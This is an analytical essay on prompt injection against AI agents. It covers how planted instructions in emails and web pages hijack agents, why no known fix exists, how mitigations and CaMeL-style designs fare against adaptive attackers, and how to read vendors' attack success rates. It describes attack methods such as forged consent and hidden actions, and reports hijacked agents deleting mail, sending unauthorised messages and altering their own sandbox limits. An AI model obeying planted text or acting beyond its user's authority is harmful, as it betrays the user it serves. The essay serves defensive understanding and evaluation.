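# Shipping AI agents with a vulnerability that has no known fix

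## Prompt injection and why it has no known fix

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a user's behalf through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. The model only produces text. Ordinary software gives it the user's request and a list of tools, checks its output for tool calls, carries them out, and adds the results to the text the model works from. This process repeats until the task is complete.

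Prompt injection is an attack on this loop. Someone plants an instruction in a web page, an email or a file, and an agent that should only have read the text obeys it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes the attack as social engineering in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model. Security researchers call this the indirect form. In the direct form, users type the attack themselves. Companies sell agents to the public while conceding that they cannot rule the attack out.

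### How an injection works

OpenAI, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published a worked example. Atlas is the company's web browser, and its agent can click and type there as the user would. The attack goes like this:

1. An attacker sends the user an email that contains an instruction to write to the user's chief executive and resign.
2. Later the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply.
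3. In the course of that task the agent comes across the attacker's email, whose text now sits beside the user's request in the material the model works from.
4. The model takes the planted instruction for a genuine one and calls the email tool. The surrounding software cannot tell whose wish lies behind the call, so the letter goes out.
5. The agent never writes the out-of-office reply, and the user has resigned.

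OpenAI's own automated attacker found this route in testing, and the company then trained the agent against it. But the attack required only an address to write to, not a password or a browser bug.

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explained that for an injection to steal data, the agent needs three capabilities at once: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can write, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that reads email is exposed to such content because anyone can write to it. Outside communication is hard to block completely, because even loading an image from a web address can send out stolen text as part of the address.

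Willison listed seventeen exploits of this sort between April 2023 and June 2025, against products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors dealt with almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel the data left through, but the models continued to follow planted instructions.

Removing any one of the three capabilities should prevent this kind of theft, but other harm remains possible, such as the resignation letter, which discloses no secret. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance, told a conference in June 2026 that attacks had already worked with only two of the three capabilities present (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

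### Fix and mitigation

Blocking a channel is a mitigation: it makes attacks rarer, costlier or less harmful and leaves the cause in place. A fix removes the cause, so that no attack of the class can succeed. (A vulnerability class is a family of flaws with one underlying cause, as opposed to a single bug.)

SQL injection is the standard example of a class of vulnerability that has a fix. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. If a web shop builds a command by pasting in whatever a customer types in the "name" field, a customer can type a piece of SQL there and make the database run it, possibly returning every record. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the command with a blank in it and sends the customer's text separately as a value for the blank. What the command does is determined without using that value, so nothing a customer types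 can become a command, and the shop doesn't need to recognise attacks to block them.

A language model has no such blank. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's email as one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, and uses that sequence to predict the next token. Developers can put markers around the email, but the markers are tokens too, and an attacker can imitate them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns security professionals against comparing the two for this reason. Many of them, according to the article, assume that the fix for SQL injection will also work for prompt injection.

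A programmer decides in advance which parts of a database query are commands and which are data, but for an agent this can change from one task to the next. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is material to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. So even a perfect label marking the sentence as part of the document would not settle whether the agent should act on it.

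David C proposes an older idea, the confused deputy, as a better guide. A deputy here is a program with more rights than the people who use it. For example, a shared compiler might have permission to write to a company's billing file when ordinary users do not. If a user names the billing file as the place to store the compiler's output, the compiler uses its own authority to overwrite the file. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy like this one by making the compiler check each file name against the rights of the user who supplied it.

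An agent with an inbox is also a deputy, because it has the right to send mail from the user's account and a stranger does not. But the fix for a confused deputy isn't available here, because the check requires knowing whose request each call carries out, and the model keeps no reliable record of that. David C therefore calls the model "inherently confusable". He thinks prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" (meaning fixed, in the sense above) in the way SQL injection can be, and he wants developers to design for injections that succeed.

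OpenAI takes much the same position. It describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", likens it to scams on the web, and concedes that the nature of the attack makes deterministic guarantees difficult. Neither statement proves that a fix is impossible, and a company may have its own reasons to keep expectations low. But OpenAI would also have a strong commercial reason to announce a fix if it had one.

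### What each mitigation leaves open

An injected email passes several points on its way to becoming an action, and developers have put a defence at each of them.

The first is an input classifier, a separate model that inspects incoming text and rejects what looks like an attack. It catches crude attempts, but OpenAI reports in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that such systems usually miss fully developed attacks, which no longer look like commands. OpenAI's example reads like a routine memo about a restructuring, and it worked half the time when tested with one particular user request. OpenAI says that detecting such a text amounts to detecting a lie, often without the context needed to expose it.

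*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested two versions of Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta, on 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause: one claimed that the assistant already had authority to act, and the other made a neutral request. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test was deliberately hard, since neither email used the vocabulary that these classifiers look for, and it doesn't measure how well they detect cruder attacks.

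Developers can also mark untrusted text with special characters or an encoding and tell the model to treat it as data. A variant called prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. According to David C, Microsoft found that marking makes injection harder. Marking still relies on the model to follow the instruction to treat the marked text as data.

Training works on the model itself. OpenAI built an automated attacker, a language model that it rewarded for successful attacks. The attacker tries an injection on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's full reasoning, revises the attack and tries again. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the attacks it found, which leaves a gap for any it missed. Training can also make a model more vulnerable to some injections. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version that researchers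 had trained to resist injections. When the user had asked only for a summary and an email falsely claimed authority, the original sent a reply in 54% of cases and SecAlign in 88%. They suspect that the training suppressed responses to the typical wording of attacks but did little to improve the model's judgement of what the user had allowed. The result comes from one model under one system prompt, so this side effect may not be general.

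Screening happens after the model selects an action and before the action is carried out. OpenAI's version, Safe Url, tries to detect when an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, then either blocks the transmission or shows the user the data and asks for approval. This works well against data theft because it does not depend on how the attacker manipulated the model. It does less to stop the resignation letter, which contains nothing secret and goes to someone the user might well write to. When screening cannot resolve a case, the user has to decide.

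The last control is the sandbox, which confines the agent to certain files, programs or network addresses. Ordinary code enforces these limits without relying on a model's judgement, so the control is deterministic. But the agent can do anything within the limits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where an injected agent can still send sensitive data out in a plausible message. According to Poireault, Fogel told the same conference about lists of approved commands that had made attacks easier, because the agent already had permission to run every command the attacker needed. He also described cases in which the agent's own output had changed the limits of its sandbox.

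### Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Developers long tested the combined effect of these measures by running a fixed collection of known attacks and reporting the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. Many reported rates near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead tested twelve published defences against adaptive attackers, who change the attack in response to the defence.

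Each attack was a loop in which the attacker proposed a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. Three kinds of program ran this loop. One followed the model's gradients, one used reinforcement learning, and one bred variants as a genetic algorithm does. More than 500 people also did it by hand in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work.

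Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Spotlighting (a form of marking) and prompt sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but adaptive search succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks got past three of the four input classifiers more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the tool calls. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time, rising to 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

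These rates cannot be used to rank the twelve defences, because the benchmarks differ and two of the defences mainly target jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden material out of a model. The attackers had generous computing power and, against the classifiers, could see the confidence score after each try. A rate of 95% therefore means that a determined attacker with many attempts nearly always got through in the end, not that 95 of 100 malicious emails in an ordinary inbox would work. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the finding about method has aged better than the rates. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is still weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones. Willison similarly objects to products that advertise 95% detection, which is a failing grade in web security because an attacker who fails simply tries again.

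### Designs that do give guarantees

Unlike the twelve defences, some designs claim to make an injection harmless whatever the model does, by restricting the agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

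| Pattern | How it works | What a planted text can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it sits in the results | Using what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of a planned email | Changing course after reading |
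| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own document | Passing free text onward |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and never sees untrusted text; another reads it and has no tools | Falsify an extracted detail, such as an address | Planning around what the text contains |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Alter the data that the program handles | Steps that the program did not foresee |
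| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model composes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the deletion | Answers that draw on the wording of the request |

The best-known design of this family is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's dual LLM pattern and repairs a weakness in it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. A planning model, which sees only the request, writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the address and send the reminder. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the address. In the plain dual LLM pattern, an attacker could make this second model return the attacker's own address,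 and the reminder (or a confidential document) would go there. CaMeL runs the program in an interpreter that tags every value with its origin, so an address taken from an email is marked as untrusted. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy, for instance that mail may go only to known addresses, and stops or asks the user if the policy isn't met. An injection can therefore still alter a value, but it cannot issue an instruction (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

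According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the guarantee is that the user's request and other trusted information fix a plan of possible tool calls. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can never add one. The policies restrict what data may flow into each call.

The same researchers tested CaMeL on a benchmark of 112 professional tasks that several agents had to solve together. It lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Much of the loss seems to shrink as models get better at planning ahead. The researchers also found that when one agent passes work to another, text that the first had treated as untrusted can reach the second as part of its instructions, and the guarantee no longer holds. They fix this with a separate channel for data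 between agents, which reduces performance slightly further.

Debenedetti and colleagues, quoted by Willison, acknowledge that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection. Users have to write and maintain its policies, and people asked to approve too many actions stop reading what they approve.

A blunter control is to withdraw the tools altogether. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan but never obeys planted text. The agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the twin would not also leak. Dongol gives a machine-checked proof that an agent meets this standard if, when it first reads untrusted data, the software permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call. (The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call, and that the attacker sees what the agent sends but not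 its timing.) However, an agent that loses its email tool after reading a message cannot answer it. Dongol also leaves out harmful acts that leak nothing, which would include the resignation letter, and agents whose model chooses every call as it goes along.

A general-purpose browser agent is of that last kind. OpenAI advises users against requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", but such requests are a large part of the agent's appeal. The agent can't plan its actions before reading the emails, because the emails determine what needs doing. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer meaningful guarantees while both agents and defences rely on the current class of language models. They recommend building narrower agents.

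### Attempts to prove that no fix exists

In 2026 several groups tried to turn this pessimism into mathematics. Their results differ a good deal in how much they establish.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask whether a model could keep track internally of who wrote what. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a given word gets the same numbers whether the developer or the attacker wrote it. Suppose an ideal observer sees one such internal representation and must guess whether its source was trusted or untrusted, each being equally likely. The lowest error rate the observer can achieve is

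½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the representations of trusted and untrusted text never overlap and 0 if they follow the same distribution. Any overlap makes some error unavoidable. From this, together with the fact that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that produces tool calls, they conclude that nothing inside the model can guarantee perfect prevention.

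The theorem applies when trusted and untrusted text go through one shared pipeline, no tamper-proof mechanism keeps them apart, and decisions about tools come out of that same pipeline. An external policy engine breaks the last condition, so the theorem does not cover designs like CaMeL. The theorem also assumes, without proving it, that the overlap exists in the model's deeper layers. The property it proves impossible to guarantee is that decisions depend on the meaning of untrusted text and never on its encoding. This property is different from immunity to injection, because a model that obeyed every planted instruction, whether in plain English or encoded, would satisfy it.

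*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on wrappers, which are functions that rewrite each prompt before the model sees it. The proof assumes that a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. Safe prompts form a region whose edge is the threshold of danger. A wrapper that changes nothing inside the region and makes no sudden jumps cannot change the points on its edge either. At least one prompt exactly at the threshold therefore passes through unchanged, so the wrapper cannot make every outcome strictly safe. The proof is machine-checked, but its practical reach is small. The theorem does not cover a filter that rejects prompts outright, because rejection is a sudden jump. The paper also lists training, output filters and human review as defenses outside the theorem. A prompt at the threshold is also not yet a successful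 attack, and proving that some prompts stay dangerous requires a further condition on how steeply the danger rises beyond the edge.

A third approach comes from the theory of computation. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, define a perfect guard as a program that blocks every forbidden output of a model and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite text, such a guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine in finite time whether the policy forbids any given text. Such an algorithm could serve as the guard, and vice versa. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do harm when run is not, because no algorithm can tell in general what an arbitrary program will do, or even whether it will stop. Every guard for an undecidable policy errs on infinitely many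 texts. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) extends this style of argument to agents, on the grounds that a model with tools and an external memory can carry out any computation. This argument depends on the memory being able to grow without limit.

Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem puts no lower bound on the average error, so a guard could fail on infinitely many texts and still rarely fail in use. They also prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on a named set of actions without error if it sees every action a running program takes and can stop each one. This supports the NCSC's preference for limiting what the agent does over filtering what it reads. Choosing which actions to ban is harder, because an email agent, for example, has to be able to send email.

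Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make the simplest argument, and the one closest to the resignation letter's. They compare two situations. In one, an email truthfully says that the department head has approved a refund. In the other, an attacker has written the same words. An agent that cannot verify the claim observes the same thing in both cases, so it must issue the refund with the same probability, p. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. These two error probabilities always add up to 1, so better training can change p but not the sum.

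The argument depends on whether such pairs of situations exist. The two researchers say they have not proved this, because it depends on what the agent can check in a given deployment. The agent can tell some pairs apart by checking a cryptographic signature or asking the user. The researchers expect that others will always remain, because an attacker can keep inventing new contexts and each verification method covers only some of them. In an experiment, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite emails to get a second copy of the model, working as an email assistant, to send a message its user had not authorised. The rewritten emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, mostly by forging evidence of the user's consent, while the original emails succeeded in less than 1%. Sonnet 4.6 is no longer a leading model, but forged consent would also mislead a human assistant, and a more intelligent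 model would still not know whether the user had really consented.

### What "no known fix" claims

"No known fix" means that nobody can give a general guarantee against prompt injection for an unrestricted agent, one that reads text from strangers and then chooses freely among tools that can do harm. Some restricted agents do have proven guarantees. The word "known" is necessary because no result so far rules out a useful agent built on an architecture outside the theorem by Pant and colleagues. They name several that would fall outside it, such as models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders.

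Attacks can fail most of the time even though prompt injection has no known fix. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 injected tasks on each of five models. Without CaMeL, the attacks never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and succeeded 1.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The researchers warn that the zero does not show immunity, because the benchmark contains only a limited set of attacks, and large-scale adaptive testing has found successful attacks on every leading model it covered. OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model will one day resist manipulation better than a human employee does. That would be a very good mitigation, but OpenAI still could not promise any particular user that the next malicious email would fail.

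## Residual risk: what published attack rates measure

Residual risk is the likelihood and severity of the harm that remain after all mitigations are in place. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss. For prompt injection the likelihood itself has two parts, so that

expected harm = E × p × L,

where E is the number of times agents meet a planted instruction over some period, p is the share of those meetings in which the agent obeys, and L is the average harm when it does. An attack success rate is an estimate of p, for one model under one kind of attack.

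Two products with the same attack success rate can carry very different risks, because L depends mostly on what a hijacked agent can reach. Since 1995, browsers' same-origin policy has stopped one website from reading another site's data. It keeps a malicious page from reading a bank's page in the next tab, but it doesn't protect the bank's page from an agent that can read both. Early in 2026, University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent fetch data from other sites, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026).

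### Anthropic's browser figures

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser agent since August 2025, with enough detail about the tests to interpret each rate. The agent began as Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude models click and type in the user's browser. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reported results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without mitigations and 11.2% with them. In one early successful attack, an email posing as a notice from the employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking the user first. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields that humans cannot see, the success rate fell from 35.7% to 0% with mitigations.

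In November 2025 Anthropic switched to a different attacker, a program that tried and combined known techniques and made 100 attempts in each test environment. Against the company's new model, Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards and 1.4% with the latest ones. Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model encountered, since an agent that never opens a malicious page hasn't shown that it can resist the attack. It said that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

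The same chart shows that in November, the safeguards from the August launch lowered the new attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 7.6%. In August, mitigations had halved the success rate. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but the safeguards were clearly much better at stopping the August attacks than the November ones.

The test changed again with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, which describes 129 browser environments with attacks from professional red-teamers (people who attack a system with its owner's permission). Anthropic chose environments where the agent always sees the attack, allowed ten attempts in each, and used a program to check whether the attack had worked. It tested each model first without added safeguards and then in "auto mode", its strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode combines probes that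 scan incoming content for injected instructions with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

| Test | Model | No safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025: 123 cases | Claude in the pilot | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025: automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026: 129 environments, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
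| July 2026: the same | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |

The last column falls from 11.2% to zero down the table, but the column beside it doesn't show the same steady progress. There, Opus 4.8 did nearly four times as badly as the earlier Opus 4.5 because the attacks had become harder.

When Anthropic later opened the Chrome extension to all paying customers, it tested Opus 4.5 against a current set of red-teamers' attacks, using the best safeguards available in November 2025. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that 16.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 17.6% without safeguards. The same model and probes had scored 1.4% on an earlier test. Some of the gap may come from the settings, since the later run had the model's extended reasoning switched off and used a different grader. However, the new grader produces fewer false positives, which should have lowered the rate. A user who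 read "1.4%" in November 2025 as the chance of being hijacked by a competent attacker underestimated the risk by a factor of about twelve.

By then, no attack in the older test succeeded against Opus 5 or two other current models, even without safeguards, so Anthropic retired it. That was sensible, but it means that changes in these rates over a long period reflect changes in the tests as much as changes in the products.

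Attack success rates also depend on a model's settings. Opus 4.8's 31.5% rate in the browser was measured with extended reasoning, and without it the rate was 17.8%. In coding tasks, however, extended reasoning lowered the rate from 17.44% to 7.03%. More capable models don't reliably resist attacks better, either. Without safeguards, 29.7% of browser attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model than Opus 5, compared with 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than people do. That may still prove true, but these results offer little support for it.

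The card gives no browser figure for probes without auto mode, although people use that setting in Claude Cowork, another of Anthropic's agent products, which always runs with probes. Anthropic left it out to compare the bare model, which nobody can use as a product, with its safest configuration, which only some people use.

### What repeated attempts do to a rate

In February 2026, Anthropic published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 by number of attempts. In a test where the agent operates a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, as VentureBeat reported.

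If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance that all 200 would fail would be 0.822²⁰⁰, or about one in 10¹⁷. Yet the attacker failed on all 200 attempts in more than a fifth of cases.

The 17.8% figure is an average over scenarios that differ greatly in how easily they break. The larger figures, 78.6% and 57.1%, equal 11 out of 14 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's interface test in the later Opus 5 card has 14 scenarios. They are therefore very probably shares of scenarios that broke at least once. If three scenarios never break and the other eleven break on about 23% of attempts, the average over all fourteen is 17.8% and the share broken within 200 attempts is 78.6%. This matches both published figures without assuming independence across scenarios.

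In general, if scenario i breaks with probability pᵢ on each try, the chance of a break within k tries is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over the scenarios. This is never more than the figure obtained by putting the average rate into the formula, and the gap grows as the scenarios become more unequal. It shows up across Anthropic's tests:

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if all attempts were alike | Observed |
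|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | about 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 97.7% | 62.8% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67.5% | 32.5% |

The Opus 4.5 rates come from a test by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The simple formula is nearly right at ten attempts but badly wrong at a hundred, because by then the attacker has already broken most of the scenarios that will break.

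Opus 5 is the extreme case. In the interface test with reasoning on, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the fourteen scenarios, which had a success rate of 7.5%. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to any one user's risk. Someone whose daily work resembles the weak scenario faces a much higher risk than the average suggests, and most other people face a lower one, but nobody knows in advance which group they are in.

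The risk from repeated attempts also depends on how many attempts a real attacker gets. Anthropic describes its tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers do not know the target's setup and risk detection each time they try. That reasoning is fair for an attacker who has to send a hundred emails to one person, but less convincing for one who subscribes to the same product, practises on a private account and sends only the email that worked.

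### What zero successes can establish

With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser environments. How high could the true success rate be and still produce this result?

If the true chance of a break in an environment is q, the chance of seeing none in 129 is (1 − q)¹²⁹. This falls to 5% when q is about 2.3%, which is the usual 95% upper bound. (A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.) Lower rates also fit the data, and zero is the single best estimate, but 129 trials are too few to distinguish a rate of 0% from 1%.

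Anthropic made ten attempts in each environment, but the table above suggests that ten attempts on the same page, with the same goal, are less informative than ten attempts on different pages. Counting every attempt as a separate trial would give 1,290 trials and lower the bound to 0.23%, which is probably too low.

Either bound also holds only if the trials resemble the attacks the product will meet, which can't be checked by arithmetic. The bound covers new attacks from the same source as the old ones, but not a technique that no red-teamer thought of. Such a change of source raised the attack rate for Opus 4.5 from 1.4% to 16.7%. It is also unclear how far the attackers adapted. Anthropic describes people who refine their attacks through interactions with the model, but does not specify whether they refined them against auto mode as well. Nasr and colleagues found that such refinement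 can make the difference between an attack rate of 1% and one of 95%.

### From a rate to a number of hijacks

The 0.08% for Opus 4.8 in auto mode is one success in 1,290 attempts. Suppose that agents with this protection meet ten million planted instructions in a year. The ten million is invented, purely to show the arithmetic. Then

10,000,000 × 0.0008 = 8,000 hijacks.

An attack rate that rounds to zero on a chart still produces thousands of victims at scale. The estimate is also imprecise. Even treating every attempt as independent, one success in 1,290 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.002% to 0.43%, which means between 200 and 43,000 hijacks for the same exposure.

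Residual risk also depends on severity, for which this example uses a second invented figure. If one hijack in a hundred costs the user $5,000 and the rest cost nothing, 8,000 hijacks cost $400,000. Preventing half of the costly hijacks, for example by keeping the agent away from payment pages, saves as much as halving the attack success rate. A maker can therefore lower the residual risk substantially without changing the attack success rate it publishes.

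Most planted text is presumably cruder than what professional red-teamers write, so the real p for an ordinary encounter should be lower than 0.08%. But the hijacks would not be spread evenly over time. As Anthropic points out, a single text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, so most of a year's hijacks could come from one popular page. An expected loss doesn't show this, and an insurer or a regulator would want to know how large the losses could be on a bad day as well as on average.

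### Why companies' figures do not compare

The largest public test of indirect injection is a competition that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and the British and American government institutes for AI security. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

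To count as a success, an attack normally had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and the injected agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. An attack that caused the harmful action but showed in the reply would usually have counted as a success in one of Anthropic's tests but not in this one.

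The choice of denominator matters as much. Participants could try an attack, look at the response, and submit the attack for judging only if it seemed promising. The 8,648 successes over the three weeks were 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The lower rate is closer to what a target of indiscriminate attacks would experience, and the higher rate is closer to what happens when attackers test their attacks before using them.

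Gray Swan later built a benchmark from a second round, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had transferred well between models. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the same summer, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. The best model from outside Anthropic, Meta's Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. These figures come from Anthropic's own card. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards but ran its rivals' models through their public services, which may include some, so the difference should if anything favour the rivals. Anthropic also warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the others, because participants had attacked that model to produce the collection. The tenfold gap between Opus 5 and Sol within 15 attempts is too large for these details to explain, but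 it holds only for this collection of attacks.

OpenAI's headline number is a different kind of measurement. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, a successor to the one that found the resignation letter, that learned by playing against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for making a defender fail, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their task, so each side forced the other to improve. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

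That number isn't comparable to Anthropic's 0% because it measures direct injections, while the danger to an agent's user comes from third parties. More importantly, Sol was tested by the same attacker it had trained against, so the result shows that the training worked against that attacker. For indirect attacks, OpenAI gives only a threshold. It reports that Sol resists more than 97% of them on several OpenAI benchmarks for browsing and developer tools, which means that less than 3% succeed.

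GPT-Red's results also cast doubt on attack rates measured with human attackers. OpenAI rebuilt the competition's environment and tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1, an older model. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability because their participants knew the exact action to aim for and saw the conversation in advance. That bound applies only to attackers of similar skill, and a program that searches longer can exceed it.

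PromptArmor, a security company, tested newer models in *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that plants attacks in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Two Google models had the lowest attack rates, Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.4% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%. GPT-6 Astra scored 7.6%, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 both 10.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 33.3%. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks, so it gains from high numbers, but it has no obvious reason to favour one lab over another. The margins of error for Astra and the two Claude models are about four points either way, so their order is uncertain, but Carbon clearly did better than Sol.

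GPT-5.6 Sol has published failure rates of 0.05% against its own training partner, 3.1% against Gray Swan's collection with one attempt, 20.0% against the same collection with fifteen attempts, and 33.3% in PromptArmor's office tasks. Opus 5 has published rates of 0%, 0.2%, 2.0%, 3.70% and 10.0%. All of these figures may be accurate, and a company could quote its most flattering one without lying. That is a reason to distrust any rate reported without the attacker, the number of attempts, the safeguards and the definition of success.

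The figures are more useful for comparing models within one test. Under the same attacks in the same environments, Opus 4.8 was hijacked 31.5% of the time, compared with 3.70% for Opus 5, so Opus 5 is harder to hijack in those conditions. Rankings that hold across several tests also deserve some trust. For example, Opus 5 beat Sol on both Gray Swan's benchmark and PromptArmor's.

### The claim that browser injection "may have been solved"

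The Decoder reported the zero attack rate across 129 environments under a headline suggesting that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection. Boris Cherny of Anthropic more cautiously called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a remark that Willison (2026) reposted.

Cherny's account holds up well. Opus 5 resisted attacks better than its predecessor in coding, graphical interfaces and the browser, and on Gray Swan's external collection of attacks. Combining it with auto mode is good design, because an attack has to get past one check on what comes in and another on what goes out. Hijacking this product took far more skill in mid-2026 than hijacking its predecessor did a year earlier.

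The headline holds up less well. "Solved" should mean a fix, and auto mode is a mitigation, since both of its layers are models judging text. The results from the 129 environments are consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3%. Attacks also got past the same safeguards on a neighbouring model, Claude Fable 5, at a rate of 0.3%. Anthropic checked those cases by hand and found that all were of low severity. Companies rarely report L alongside p in this way. Anthropic also calls prompt injection "a moving target" in the same announcement.

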